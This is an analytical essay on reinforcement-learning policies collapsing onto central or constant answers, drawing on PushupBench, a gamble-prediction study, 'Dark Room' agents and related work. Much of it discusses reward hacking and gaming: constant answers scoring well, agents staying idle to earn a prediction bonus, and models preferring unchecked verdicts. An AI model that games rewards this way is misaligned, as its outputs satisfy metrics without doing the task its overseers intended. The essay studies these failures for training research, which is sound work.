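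*PushupBench* reports results in which a constant answer beats a model on exact-match accuracy but loses to it on R². Always answering "10" was exactly right on 9.9% of the test clips, against 4.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. R², calculated without errors above 50, was −0.21 for the constant and 0.09 for Claude. Even a strict reward can therefore favour a constant, since an exact-match reward would give "10" about twice as much as Claude. Designers who want low squared error should choose Claude.

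Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, find a similar boundary when training adds a reward for correctness to an easier one, such as a reward for brevity. In their simplified model, if the sum treats both rewards alike, GRPO's averaged updates always lead to the behaviour that earns the easy reward more reliably. When the designers care only about correctness, this is hacking exactly when the harder behaviour would have succeeded more often. If trying harder never helps, the policy loses nothing by taking the easy reward. Their model does not include central answers, but the distinction between a policy that cannot do better and one that could is much the same.

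### The dispute over the name

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider Skalse's notion of an unhackable reward too restrictive to be useful, and they do not think a mediocre result is necessarily a hack. They define hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when the policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse's.

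By this test, the same collapse can count as hacking for one model and not for another. *PushupBench* started from a model that was exactly right on 8.2% of the test clips, with an R² of −0.34. Collapsing to "10" on every clip would have raised both figures, to 9.9% and −0.21, so it would not have been hacking. The same collapse would have lowered both figures for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, which began at 11.8% and 0.36.

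*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies a similar comparison to each update. An update induces hacking if it raises the training reward and lowers the intended one. Replacing random guesses with "10" might not count as hacking under this definition, but replacing a useful, imperfect count with "10" would.

Some researchers describe collapse without blaming the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reward hacking does not fully explain why policies concentrate on one outcome, because maximising expected reward alone can produce this concentration. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a model trained with GRPO to predict how people choose between two gambles. The model calculated each option's expected value,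 then predicted a 50% split for every problem. The paper calls this "mode collapse", lists it among the failures of reinforcement learning, and suggests that the data may have contributed, since 50% was the most common proportion.

Others use the term more broadly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, which covers a constant answer whether or not a better policy was attainable. Wang and colleagues include behaviour that either bypasses or degrades the intended objective. *PushupBench* classifies the constant "10" as reward hacking, even though that constant would have outscored its starting model. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) counts training on majority votes as reward hacking if the policy settles on a wrong answer, but not if the majority is right.

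A serious argument for the broad usage is that designers judge a training run by the policy it delivers. If the reward for "10" prevented training from producing a perfect counter, it does not help them that the perfect counter would have earned more. Skalse and colleagues also do not assume that training reaches the best policy, since reinforcement learning often settles on a poor one.

But a constant answer does not always block learning. *PushupBench* compared three rewards, and the proportional one reached the highest R² despite leading to early collapse. By contrast, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a lasting collapse in language-model agents with an added reward for prediction. After the experimenters removed the part of the update that had amplified the reward, all 11 checkpoints over the next 50 steps stayed at exactly zero. Those agents were not giving central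 answers, so the result shows only that a collapse can outlast one of its causes.

Calling an answer reward hacking also requires knowing why the model gave it. The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty training reward from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task it was given, and proposes keeping "reward hacking" for the former. Under that definition, a model's answers alone are not enough to diagnose reward hacking. In *PushupBench*, for example, the starting model tended to answer around 10 before training on the counting reward, so that reward cannot have caused the habit.

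The narrower usage is more helpful for deciding what to fix. If the reward ranks answering "10" above a better policy that the learner can reach, the designers need a different reward. If the better policy would earn more but training never reaches it, the reward already ranks the two correctly, and a stronger starting model or better data may do more good. *PushupBench* eventually attributed its unstable training mainly to the data. It removed the fast clips and every clip with exactly ten repetitions but kept the proportional reward, and exact accuracy rose from 5.9% to 14.5%.

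## How training settles on one answer

A policy can settle on a central answer even when solving the task would earn more reward, because each update compares only the answers the policy has just sampled. If none of them comes from a working solution, the update compares only guesses, and a guess near the middle usually earns the most reward.

### One update, worked through

GRPO turns the rewards of a group of rollouts for one input into advantages. The advantage of rollout i is

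$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}$$

where r_i is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, and sd(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update, and its size sets the strength. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division and use only the top line.

Suppose three inputs have the correct answers 4, 10 and 16. A policy that cannot tell them apart samples the answers 4, 10, 16 and 10 for each input, and the reward is 1 − |error|/12. The table gives the advantages before division.

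| Correct answer | Average reward | "4" | Each "10" | "16" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 16 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Sum | | −0.25 | **+0.25** | −0.25 |

Each of the three answers is right for exactly one input, but only "10" gains overall, because the reward gives partial credit. With an exact-match reward, the same samples would give every answer a sum of zero.

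Averaged over the three inputs, "10" earns a reward of 0.667 and the policy as a whole earns 0.583. Three times the difference is the 0.25 in the table. So if a policy cannot distinguish between its inputs, undivided advantages push it towards the constant answer that earns the most over the dataset.

When advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, each "10" gains 1 in total and each extreme answer loses 1. The larger numbers matter little in themselves, since a higher learning rate would have the same effect. But division also gives more influence to the input whose answer is 10, where the central answer earns the most reward. Rewards vary least on that input, so division enlarges its advantages the most. They grow from 50% to about 71% of the size of the largest advantages on the other inputs.

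Division also keeps the push strong as the policy's answers get closer together. If the policy samples 9, 10, 11 and 10 for each input, the gain for "10" falls from 0.25 to 0.04 without division but stays at 1 with it.

### How updates spread between inputs

Adding up the advantages across inputs assumes that an update on one input changes the answers to the others just as much. A policy that could separate the inputs completely would learn to output "4" on the inputs where 4 is correct.

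Most cases lie in between. Suppose that a share s of every update carries over to each of the other two inputs. On the input whose answer is 4, the answer "4" gains 0.5 from its own group and loses 0.75s through the other groups. The two samples of "10" together gain nothing from this group and 0.5s through the others. The correct answer therefore gains more than "10" only if s is below 0.4. With division, the limit drops to about 0.32. This calculation covers only the first update, but it shows why a policy that distinguishes poorly between inputs can drift to the centre even when the correct answer earns the highest reward in every group.

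Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured this kind of spread for verdicts instead of numbers. Their models judged, for example, whether a Python function was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, while answering "buggy" earned a reward only if the model also supplied an input on which the function failed. In a parallel task about logical deduction, the gradients of one 3-billion-parameter model showed that an update on problems where one verdict was right moved the model's verdicts on problems where the opposite was right about as strongly as on problems of the same kind, as if a single bias governed all the answers.

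Two training runs show that updates on one kind of program can overwrite the model's answers for the other. When the training set contained both correct and buggy programs, the model called only 26% of buggy programs buggy after 10 steps. When it contained only buggy programs, the figure was 92%. But by step 30, the model trained only on buggy programs called no correct programs correct, although it had called 80% of them correct before training.

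### When every rollout agrees

Once the policy answers "10" in every rollout, every reward in a group equals the group's average, so all the advantages are zero. Learning from reward then stops, however wrong the answer is. Many GRPO runs also penalize drift from the starting model, and this penalty can still change the policy. But it moves the policy back towards the starting model, which may also tend to give central answers.

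A nearly collapsed policy still gets a signal occasionally. If it outputs "10" 99% of the time, about 96% of groups of four rollouts are unanimous, as are about 89% of groups of twelve. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, without division, the expected push between two verdicts on one input is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability of one of them. At 99% agreement, this factor is about one twenty-fifth of its value at an even split.

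Dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies rare disagreements. If eleven of twelve rollouts earn the same reward and the twelfth earns even slightly more, the twelfth gets an advantage of more than 3. If it earns slightly less, it gets an equally large penalty. Whether the policy moves away from "10" therefore depends on whether its unusual answers are better than "10" on the inputs where they occur. Random guesses will mostly be worse.

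When every attempt in a group fails, the effect on training is the same as when every attempt makes the same guess. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in a puzzle environment with hidden rules, rewarding it only for success. Most groups had no differences in reward, the updates were tiny, and the success rate stayed near that of random play, at 8.3%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way received updates about twenty times larger and reached 26.6%, although it still did not master the rules.

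### Predicting choices between gambles

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* reports that a model collapsed onto a central answer, and describes a change that prevented this. The researchers used the choices13k dataset, in which each problem offers two options. One might be $27 for certain, and the other a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The model had to predict what proportion of people chose each option.

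They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 13,102 of these problems and kept 1,462 for testing. For each problem, the policy sampled 12 rollouts, each with written reasoning followed by a prediction. The accuracy reward was one minus the absolute difference between the predicted and actual proportions, or zero if the two predicted proportions did not add up to 100%. The policy could earn up to 0.5 more for its format. An answer of 50% is never off by more than 50 percentage points, so it earns at least 0.5 for accuracy on every problem.

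Under the original GRPO, the policy collapsed to predicting 50% for every problem. The researchers tried rewards based on squared error and on cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for probabilities, as well as bonuses for diverse predictions, but none of these prevented the collapse.

Unsurprisingly, the other error measures fail. Cross-entropy, like squared error, favours the mean proportion, which would also be near 50% if the data are roughly balanced. A diversity bonus can fail because random variation earns it too.

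Training recovered when the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The average squared error on the test problems fell from 0.0694 for the starting model to 0.0148 after training. Direct supervised training on the same data reached 0.0144, which was not significantly different. The researchers again compared absolute error, squared error and cross-entropy, this time without the division, and absolute error gave the most stable training.

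Their explanation is that division gives extra weight to problems where the rewards vary little, which they describe as too easy or too hard. In the worked example, rewards vary less when the samples surround the correct answer, so problems with a true proportion near 50%, the most common value, may have counted for more. This is an inference, because the study does not report the weights of individual problems. It also gives no error figures for the collapsed runs, and the comparison involves only one model.

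Even without division, the policy gave central answers when the input held no useful information. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the human choices with random proportions spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The policy again predicted 50% for every problem, which was the best possible answer because nothing in a problem helps to predict a random number.

In another control, the artificial proportions depended only on how many possible outcomes each option had. If option A had one outcome and option B had two, two thirds of the imaginary participants chose A. The policy learned this pattern, and its accuracy reward rose towards 0.97. The training method was the same as with random proportions, so the difference came from how much information the inputs contained about the proportions.

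### A tiny reward scaled up

Division can also let a minor reward dominate training. In the main experiments of *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, language-model agents carried out household tasks in a text simulator. They earned 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step, they also predicted simple features of their next observation, such as their location, and received a bonus when their prediction score rose from one step to the next. These bonuses could total at most 0.1 points per attempt.

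If every attempt in a group failed, the task reward was the same for all of them and the bonuses supplied most of the remaining differences. Write λ for the weight of the bonus and u_i for the bonus of attempt i before weighting. When other differences are negligible, the advantage is

$$\frac{\lambda u_i-\lambda\bar u}{\lambda\operatorname{sd}(u)}=\frac{u_i-\bar u}{\operatorname{sd}(u)}$$

The bonus's weight cancels out, so reducing it does not weaken the bonus's effect. In the experiments, the largest advantages were about 7 to 9 at weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs collapsed.

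The collapsed agents predicted their next observation perfectly but never completed a task. They made prediction easy by doing almost nothing new. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. It also made far fewer invalid moves, so it looked better behaved by some surface measures. This is the "dark room" of the title, a fully predictable place that an agent has no reason to leave if its only goal is to avoid surprise.

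Leaving out the division from the start prevented the collapse. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way, with the bonus, succeeded in 51.6% of attempts late in training, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the bonus. An agent trained with neither the division nor the bonus reached 52.6%, so the bonus appears not to have helped.

The same change failed to rescue the agent when made 70 steps after success first dropped to zero, even though it reduced the largest advantages from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1. Gradually reducing the bonus to zero also failed when most of the reduction came late, but a faster reduction, completed before the decline began, kept success at 40.1%. Collapsed agents regained some randomness in their outputs without regaining any success, so random variation alone was not enough to restart learning.

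To test whether any varying bonus would cause the same collapse, a noise control replaced the prediction bonus with random values that varied just as much but the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, less than half the baseline, but the agent did not get stuck at zero during the 150 training steps. Amplified noise was therefore harmful, but the permanent collapse also needed a reward the agent could raise by changing its behaviour.

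This failure only partly resembles averaging. In both, a narrow, repetitive behaviour earns reward without solving the task, and the policy can be left with nothing better to compare it with. But the agents in the dark room made accurate predictions by choosing situations that were easy to predict, whereas a model that counts push-ups cannot choose an easier clip. The prediction bonus was also separate from the task reward, while in averaging the central answer earns the accuracy reward itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how division amplifies small differences, but only indirect evidence about numerical answers. It also used one family of models, with a single run for most conditions.

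### Starting skill

Suppose a policy sometimes guesses the centre and sometimes tries to work out the answer. Without division, training on a group with both kinds of rollout favours the kind with the higher average reward. If the policy's attempts to work out the answer are still so noisy that they earn less than the central guess, training favours guessing, even though more practice might have improved those attempts.

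Bottman and Oblomkov studied a simpler version of this choice. Let b be the certain reward for the unchecked verdict, r the reward for a successful attempt at the checked one, and p the probability that an attempt succeeds. In a group with both, the attempt has the higher expected reward when

$$pr>b$$

The researchers measured p before reinforcement learning began and tested this rule on deduction problems, program checking, and school mathematics with the option of answering "I don't know". Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, while most runs with pr/b well below 1 did.

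When pr/b was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved before it stopped making attempts. On one deduction task with pr/b at 0.95, the share of honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Meanwhile, the success rate of their attempts rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. In a comparison condition, attempts received random rewards with the same average as at the start, so improving did not increase the reward. All nine of these runs with pr/b below 1 collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with a real check survived.

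A higher starting skill could change the outcome even when the payoffs stayed the same. A model that succeeded in 66% of attempts before training survived in none of three runs. After extra training raised this rate to 77%, it survived in all three. The extra training had also settled its answers to the other kind of problem, so the higher success rate may not explain the whole difference.

These tasks have verdicts instead of central values, so the threshold does not apply directly to averaging. As in averaging, though, a safe answer can crowd out attempts that would have improved with practice. An early move towards the safe answer can also be temporary, since some runs above the threshold dipped before recovering.

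In the human-choice study, which used a numerical task, the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, ended with an average squared error of 0.0526 after reinforcement learning without division, compared with 0.0162 after supervised training. It could therefore learn to predict the choices from examples, but it learned much less well from rewards. It rarely calculated and compared expected values in its reasoning, whereas the larger model often did. This supports the idea that starting skill matters, but the study does not describe a collapse onto 50%, so it does not show that low skill caused averaging.

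Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, also had trouble with a weak starting model. They trained a language model to pick the better of two research ideas. When they applied reinforcement learning directly, they saw consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so they added supervised training before it. Their task has only two answers, so there is no middle value to settle on.

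### The range of answers sampled

A policy can learn only from answers it samples. If the correct answer is 16 and the policy gives "16" with a probability of 1%, about 11% of groups of twelve samples contain it. If the probability is 0.01%, only about one group in 800 does. Partial credit helps because the policy does not need to reach 16 in one step. If it samples 9, 10, 11 and 10, "11" earns the most and becomes more likely, and later updates may move the answer closer to 16.

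That gradual route works only if the policy can limit the change to the right inputs. Otherwise, the reward for answering "9" on an input whose answer is 4 cancels the progress towards 11.

A wide range of poor guesses can also favour central answers. In the worked example, "10" has an advantage of zero when the correct answer is 16. If one of the two "10" samples is replaced with "40", whose reward is the floor of 0, the group's average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The remaining "10" then has a positive advantage of 0.125 before division, even though it is wrong. More varied sampling helps when it includes good answers, but wild guesses can give a mediocre answer a positive advantage.

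Dividing by the standard deviation does not always favour the safe choice. In the worked example with an exact-match reward, division gives "4" and "16" a small gain and "10" a small loss, because correct answers are rarer in the groups where 4 or 16 is right. Bottman and Oblomkov likewise calculated that, for one of their models, division would lower the payoff needed for checked attempts to survive. The effect of division depends on how rewards vary within and between groups, so removing it may not solve the problem.

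### What happens to the reasoning

If every line of reasoning ends in "10", careful and careless reasoning earn the same accuracy reward, so GRPO does not favor the careful kind. A limit on output length, or another reward term that favors shorter text, could then shorten the reasoning. If it became too short to work out the answer, the policy would be less likely to sample a better answer than "10".

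This sequence is plausible, but in numerical tasks the reasoning got worse rather than shorter. In the human-choice study, the collapsed policy repeated one calculation before predicting 50%, and the policy trained on random proportions often wrote gibberish in several languages. The format reward included 0.25 for giving the prediction after some reasoning, which encouraged the policy to write something first, regardless of its content. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* reports one collapsed run in which responses shrank from 179 to 36 tokens, but that run used an additional supervised loss instead of the prediction bonus.

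Losing useful reasoning can make a model's predictions much less accurate. When the researchers in the human-choice study gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter model the successfully trained model's reasoning, its average squared error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212. When they gave the trained model the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose from 0.0148 to 0.0695, about the same as before training.

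## A measured case: counting repetitions in video

*PushupBench*, the study behind the workout examples, provides enough figures to check much of this reasoning against real training runs. The researchers calculated what a fixed answer would earn, compared three rewards on the same clips, and then repaired the training data. Surprisingly, the reward under which a fixed answer of "10" earned the most also produced the best counter.

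### The clips and the model

The benchmark has 446 clips, averaging 37 seconds. Two of the researchers cut them from 34 workout videos and labelled them by hand. The clips show 375 different exercises, so memorising a typical count for each exercise would not help much.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, an open 4-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four rollouts per clip, and divided the advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. DAPO omits the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a group of four identical answers produces no update. Its updates can raise a token's probability by a larger factor than they can lower it, and it averages the training loss over tokens instead of over rollouts.

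The first training set had 968 clips. Of these, 540 came from the short-video collection OVR-Kinetics, 325 came from the counting dataset RepCount, and the researchers annotated the other 103 themselves. They had already dropped every clip with fewer than six repetitions because they thought such clips taught the model too little about timing.

That filter probably made the central answer more attractive, because it removed the clips on which "10" gets no reward. Under the proportional counting reward, those are the clips with five repetitions or fewer. They accounted for 41% of rollouts in an earlier run without the filter.

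### What a fixed answer scores

*PushupBench* lists two constant answers beside the models' scores. The table shows the share of test clips each got exactly right, and its R².

| Answering rule or model | Exactly right | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Always "10" | 9.9% | −0.21 |
| Always "17" | 2.9% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, before training | 8.2% | −0.34 |
| The same model, trained on the first 968 clips | 5.9% | 0.23 |
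| The same model, trained on the repaired set | 14.5% | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 11.8% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 0.82 |

Each constant is a baseline for a different measure. Ten is the mode, so a policy that ignores the video can't expect to beat 9.9% exact accuracy. Seventeen is the mean, so such a policy can't expect an R² above 0. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gets fewer than ten more of the 446 clips exactly right than a policy that always answers 10, which could be luck. But its R² of 0.36 could hardly come from a constant answer.

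Training on the first set lowered exact accuracy from 8.2% to 5.9%, so it failed by that measure. But it also raised R² from −0.34 to 0.23, which means the model went from doing worse than a constant to following the true count to some extent.

The two constants also give a rough idea of what an R² means in repetitions. For a constant c, with test counts of mean μ and variance σ²,

$$R^2=-\frac{(c-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

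With c = 10, μ = 17 and R² = −0.21, the standard deviation σ is about 15. The repaired model's R² of 0.38 corresponds to a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 12 repetitions, compared with 15 for always answering "17", so it was still a poor counter. Gemini 3 Flash's typical error would be between 6 and 7.

Newer models still have trouble counting events. *The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on generated videos of bouncing balls, blinking lights and changing states. With five or more events at 2.5 per second or faster, the model got 0.2% of counts right, but it received only one frame per second, too few to show every event at that speed. Raising the rate to four frames per second increased exact accuracy on the bouncing ball from 19.6% to 29.3%. Even then, the model's reported event times hardly matched the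 real ones, so a correct count is weak evidence that a model followed the events.

### The habit came first

The untrained model's answers already clustered around 10, but its R² was even lower than that of answering "10" every time, so on balance its other answers increased its squared error. Training therefore started from a policy that often sampled "10" and rarely sampled a good count to compare with it.

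The starting scores also depend on how the model is tested. *feat* (anonymous-atom, 2026), a request to add the benchmark to a public evaluation toolkit, reports results for the same untrained model on 227 released clips. The model was exactly right on 11.9% of them, with an R² of −0.09. Compared with that score, the repaired model's 14.5% looks like a smaller improvement, although the two figures come from different sets of clips. R² was below zero in both tests.

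Other video models behave similarly. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tested seven of them, without further training, on exercise clips cut to contain an exact number of repetitions, from 1 to 20. A closer analysis of the two strongest, Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, found that their answers concentrated on a few numbers, whatever the true count. On a subset with equally many clips of each count, Qwen3-VL-8B was off by 7.88 repetitions on average, while always answering "10" would have been off by 5.

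The model's internal state contained more information about the count than its answers did. Khoshnoodi and Bargal used 1,000 labelled clips to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the count from the model's final layer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe was off by 3.05 repetitions on average, less than half the error of the model's own answers. For clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the probe was off by 3.54 and the model by 13.43. As a check, they trained a probe on shuffled labels for Cosmos-Reason2-8B, and it did no better than random guessing.

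The probe's success suggests that a model can encode partial information about the count even when it gives a habitual answer. Training might then improve the answers without teaching the model to detect repetitions from scratch. The probe does not prove, however, that the model can use this information.

The favored numbers were not always near 10. Cosmos-Reason2-8B mostly gave small numbers. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared the probabilities of the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL-8B favored "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2-8B favored "eighteen". Their results support the claim that models can favor certain numbers before training on a counting reward, but they do not explain why the model in *PushupBench* favored 10.

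### Three rewards for the same clips

The researchers compared three rewards on the first training set. The exact reward gave credit only for the correct count, and the linear reward was the proportional one. The stepped reward gave 1 for the correct count, 0.5 for an error of one, 0.2 for an error of two, and −0.3 for any larger error.

The second column of the table shows the researchers' calculation of what always answering "10" would earn on average. The third column rescales each reward so that the worst possible answer earns 0 and a correct answer earns 1.

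| Reward | Always "10" | Always "10", rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| Stepped | 0.021 | 0.247 |
| Linear | 0.651 | 0.651 |

On the common scale, "10" earns more than twice as much under the stepped reward as under the exact one. The stepped reward looks the hardest to exploit on the original scales partly because of where its scale starts. Adding 0.3 to every reward, or dividing them all by 1.3, doesn't change the advantages in this training. The linear reward is the most exploitable on either scale.

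The text of *PushupBench* understates the share of training clips on which "10" earns at least a third of the full linear reward. These are the clips with 6 to 15 repetitions, and the text gives their share as about 40%. But the paper's table shows that 307 of the 968 clips had 16 or more repetitions, and the filter had removed all clips with fewer than six. That leaves 661 clips, or 68%, with 6 to 15.

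However, the linear reward barely favoured 10 over its neighbours. By the published counts, always answering "9" or always answering "11" would have earned about 0.64, only 0.01 less than "10". The reward explains why answers near 10 scored well, but the model's existing habit may better explain why it settled on 10.

The checkpoints that answered "10" for 99% of samples still scored 11% exact match, compared with 8.2% for the untrained model and 5.9% for the model trained on the first set. Choosing checkpoints by exact match could therefore have favored one that ignored the video over one that had begun to count.

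### Why the linear reward still taught counting

Despite an early collapse, the linear reward reached the highest R² of the three over 180 training steps. The researchers attribute this to its smooth scale, which lets learning continue during a partial collapse because better wrong answers still score higher than worse ones.

Suppose a clip shows 20 repetitions and the policy answers 10, 10, 10 and 12. The exact reward gives all four answers 0, and the stepped reward gives them all −0.3, so neither produces an update. The linear reward gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives "12" an advantage of about 1.7 and each "10" about −0.6. The update makes "12" more likely on this clip, even though 12 is far too low.

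On a clip of six repetitions, the same reward scores "9" higher than "10". If the policy can even roughly tell long clips from short ones, these updates raise its answers for long clips and lower them for short ones, which increases R² long before the policy can count exactly.

The exact reward requires the policy to find the right number on its own. In the early run that the researchers analysed, rollouts that did not rely on on-screen text were exactly right 9.0% of the time on clips with 6 to 10 repetitions, but very rarely on clips with more. If the four rollouts in a group were independent, about 31% of groups would contain a correct answer on clips with 6 to 10 repetitions, and about 3% on clips with 11 to 15. Nearly all the learning signal would come from clips whose correct answers were already close to the counts the model usually gave.

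An important limit of this explanation is that a nearly collapsed policy produces few groups with differing answers, so it can recover only if those few groups include answers better than "10".

The human-choice study also used partial credit and divided by the standard deviation, yet its policy stayed at 50% until the researchers removed the division. The results may differ because the counting policy had more to gain by leaving the centre on long clips. A prediction of 50% never earned less than 0.5 for accuracy, whereas "10" earns only 0.33 on a clip of 30 repetitions. This is only a possible reason, since the two studies also used different models, data and training methods.

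The choice of measure may also have helped the linear reward. R² depends on squared error, which gives the most weight to large misses on long clips, where the exact and stepped rewards provide the least signal. The ranking shows which reward best trained the model to follow the count roughly. The order might be different for exact counts.

Even so, the result is good evidence against choosing a reward only by what a constant earns. A constant's average reward measures the incentive to stay at the centre. Whether training can move the policy away from the centre also depends on how often the policy samples a better answer, and on whether the reward distinguishes that answer from a central one. The linear reward gave a constant the highest average reward, but it was also the best at distinguishing better answers.

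### A repair with two parts

The researchers then changed the data and kept the linear reward. They removed all 540 OVR-Kinetics clips, because fast movements left too few frames per repetition. From the other two sources, they removed all 37 clips with exactly ten repetitions. This left 391 clips, 40% of the original number. (They dealt separately with two other shortcuts, halving the number of frames and reading on-screen counters.)

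After training on the smaller set, the model got about 65 of the 446 test clips exactly right instead of 26, and its R² rose as well. Fewer but better clips clearly worked better here, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing the tens, because the researchers made both changes at once.

Removing only the clips with ten repetitions would have lowered the average reward for always answering "10" by just 0.04, even though "10" would no longer have been correct for any clip. On the first set, that policy earned a total of about 630 over 968 clips, an average of 0.65. Without the 103 clips with ten repetitions, each of which earned it a reward of 1, it would have earned about 527 over 865 clips, an average of 0.61.

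The deletion would remove the small peak at 10. By the published counts, "9", "10" and "11" would then earn almost the same reward. A policy that gave one of these answers to every clip would still do well, because most of its reward already came from near misses. Under the exact reward, the same deletion would reduce what "10" earns from 0.106 to zero.

These calculations show that deleting the most common answer is a weak remedy when the reward gives generous partial credit. They do not cover the repaired set, because removing OVR-Kinetics also changed the distribution of the other counts.

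Removing the fast clips has stronger independent support. OVR-Kinetics averaged 3.3 frames per repetition, compared with 11.0 for RepCount and 16.3 for the researchers' own clips. When they tested Gemini 3 Flash at different frame rates, exact accuracy rose from 17.4% at one frame per second to 42.1% at five. Khoshnoodi and Bargal found a similar effect with Cosmos-Reason2-8B. On clips of 20 repetitions, its average error fell from 14.0 at one frame per repetition to 4.6 at eight.

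*Counting Beyond Frames* (Li, Ding and Li, 2026) also traces much of the difficulty to movement between the sampled frames. Compressed video files already store estimates of that movement. The paper's method uses these estimates to guide the answers of the video model Dream-VL without retraining it, and raised the model's accuracy on one benchmark's counting questions from 23.0% to 57.5%.

Dropping OVR-Kinetics removed 66 of the 103 clips whose correct answer was exactly 10. It probably also removed many others whose few frames gave the policy a legitimate reason to answer near 10.

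Two further training runs could separate the effects. One would use 428 clips, leaving out OVR-Kinetics but keeping the other tens. The other would use 865 clips, leaving out every ten but keeping the rest of OVR-Kinetics. If the first run matched the repaired model and the second did not, the missing frames would be the better explanation.

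## Ratings, durations, probabilities and time series

The push-up study published what a fixed answer would score and checked how often the model gave that answer. Studies of other numerical tasks may report only accuracy or correlation, which can look respectable even when the answers barely depend on the input. Some of these studies publish enough detail to calculate what a fixed answer would have scored.

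### Ratings that avoid the ends of the scale

Models can lean towards central ratings without any training on a numerical reward. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models, since superseded, to score the Clock Drawing Test, a test for cognitive impairment in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven. A clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The models received the written scoring rules and 597 drawings, about 100 for each score.

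GPT-5 scored 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0 as 1s, and 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5 as 4s. The other models were less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 3 or less to 72% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5. GPT-5 also avoided the ends of the scale on 386 drawings from Thai patients.

GPT-5's ratings are compressed, but they have not collapsed to a single value. GPT-5 missed by 0.67 points on average, compared with 1.49 for always answering "3", and had a squared error corresponding to an R² of about 0.69. One of the comparison models, a convolutional network trained on clock drawings, missed by 1.46 points on average, almost as much as always answering "3", and its squared error was higher than that of always answering the mean.

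GPT-5 was within one point of the correct score for 92% of drawings, about the same as the best trained vision model (91%). But a rater could get 100% on this measure by giving a 1 to every drawing in the lower half of the scale and a 4 to every drawing in the upper half. That rater's average error would be 0.67, the same as GPT-5's. Using "within one point" as a reward would therefore give a policy no incentive to learn the other four scores.

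Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. Adding 30 scored drawings, five for each score, raised GPT-5's exact accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. They also removed the medical wording in case it was making the model cautious, but this lowered accuracy on the best drawings to 5%.

They conclude that GPT-5 tends to avoid extreme scores, rather than being unable to recognise extreme drawings. They cite 26 drawings that deserved a 4 but received a 5, compared with only 22 that deserved a 5 and received it. But GPT-5 could equally be unable to tell the two groups apart, since a merely cautious rater would give most of its 5s to the best drawings. Caution is a better explanation at the low end of the scale, where about 34 drawings that deserved a 0 received it and only 2 that deserved a 1 received a 0.

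Some error towards the centre is also unavoidable, because a rater cannot score a drawing below 0 or above 5. The best trained vision model is therefore a useful comparison. It erred towards the centre on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The difference is statistically significant but modest.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have given the four models human raters' reluctance to use extreme scores. They did not train any of the models, so they could not test this. Their results show that a model can favour central ratings before any training on a rating task, much as the push-up model favoured 10 before it was trained to count.

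### A loose tolerance without collapse

*Q-Insight* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO to rate the quality of photographs from 1 to 5, and the model did not collapse. The targets were the average human ratings of about 7,000 photographs. A rating within 0.35 of the target earned a reward of 1, and any other rating earned 0. The model also learned a second task, naming the type and severity of distortion in an image.

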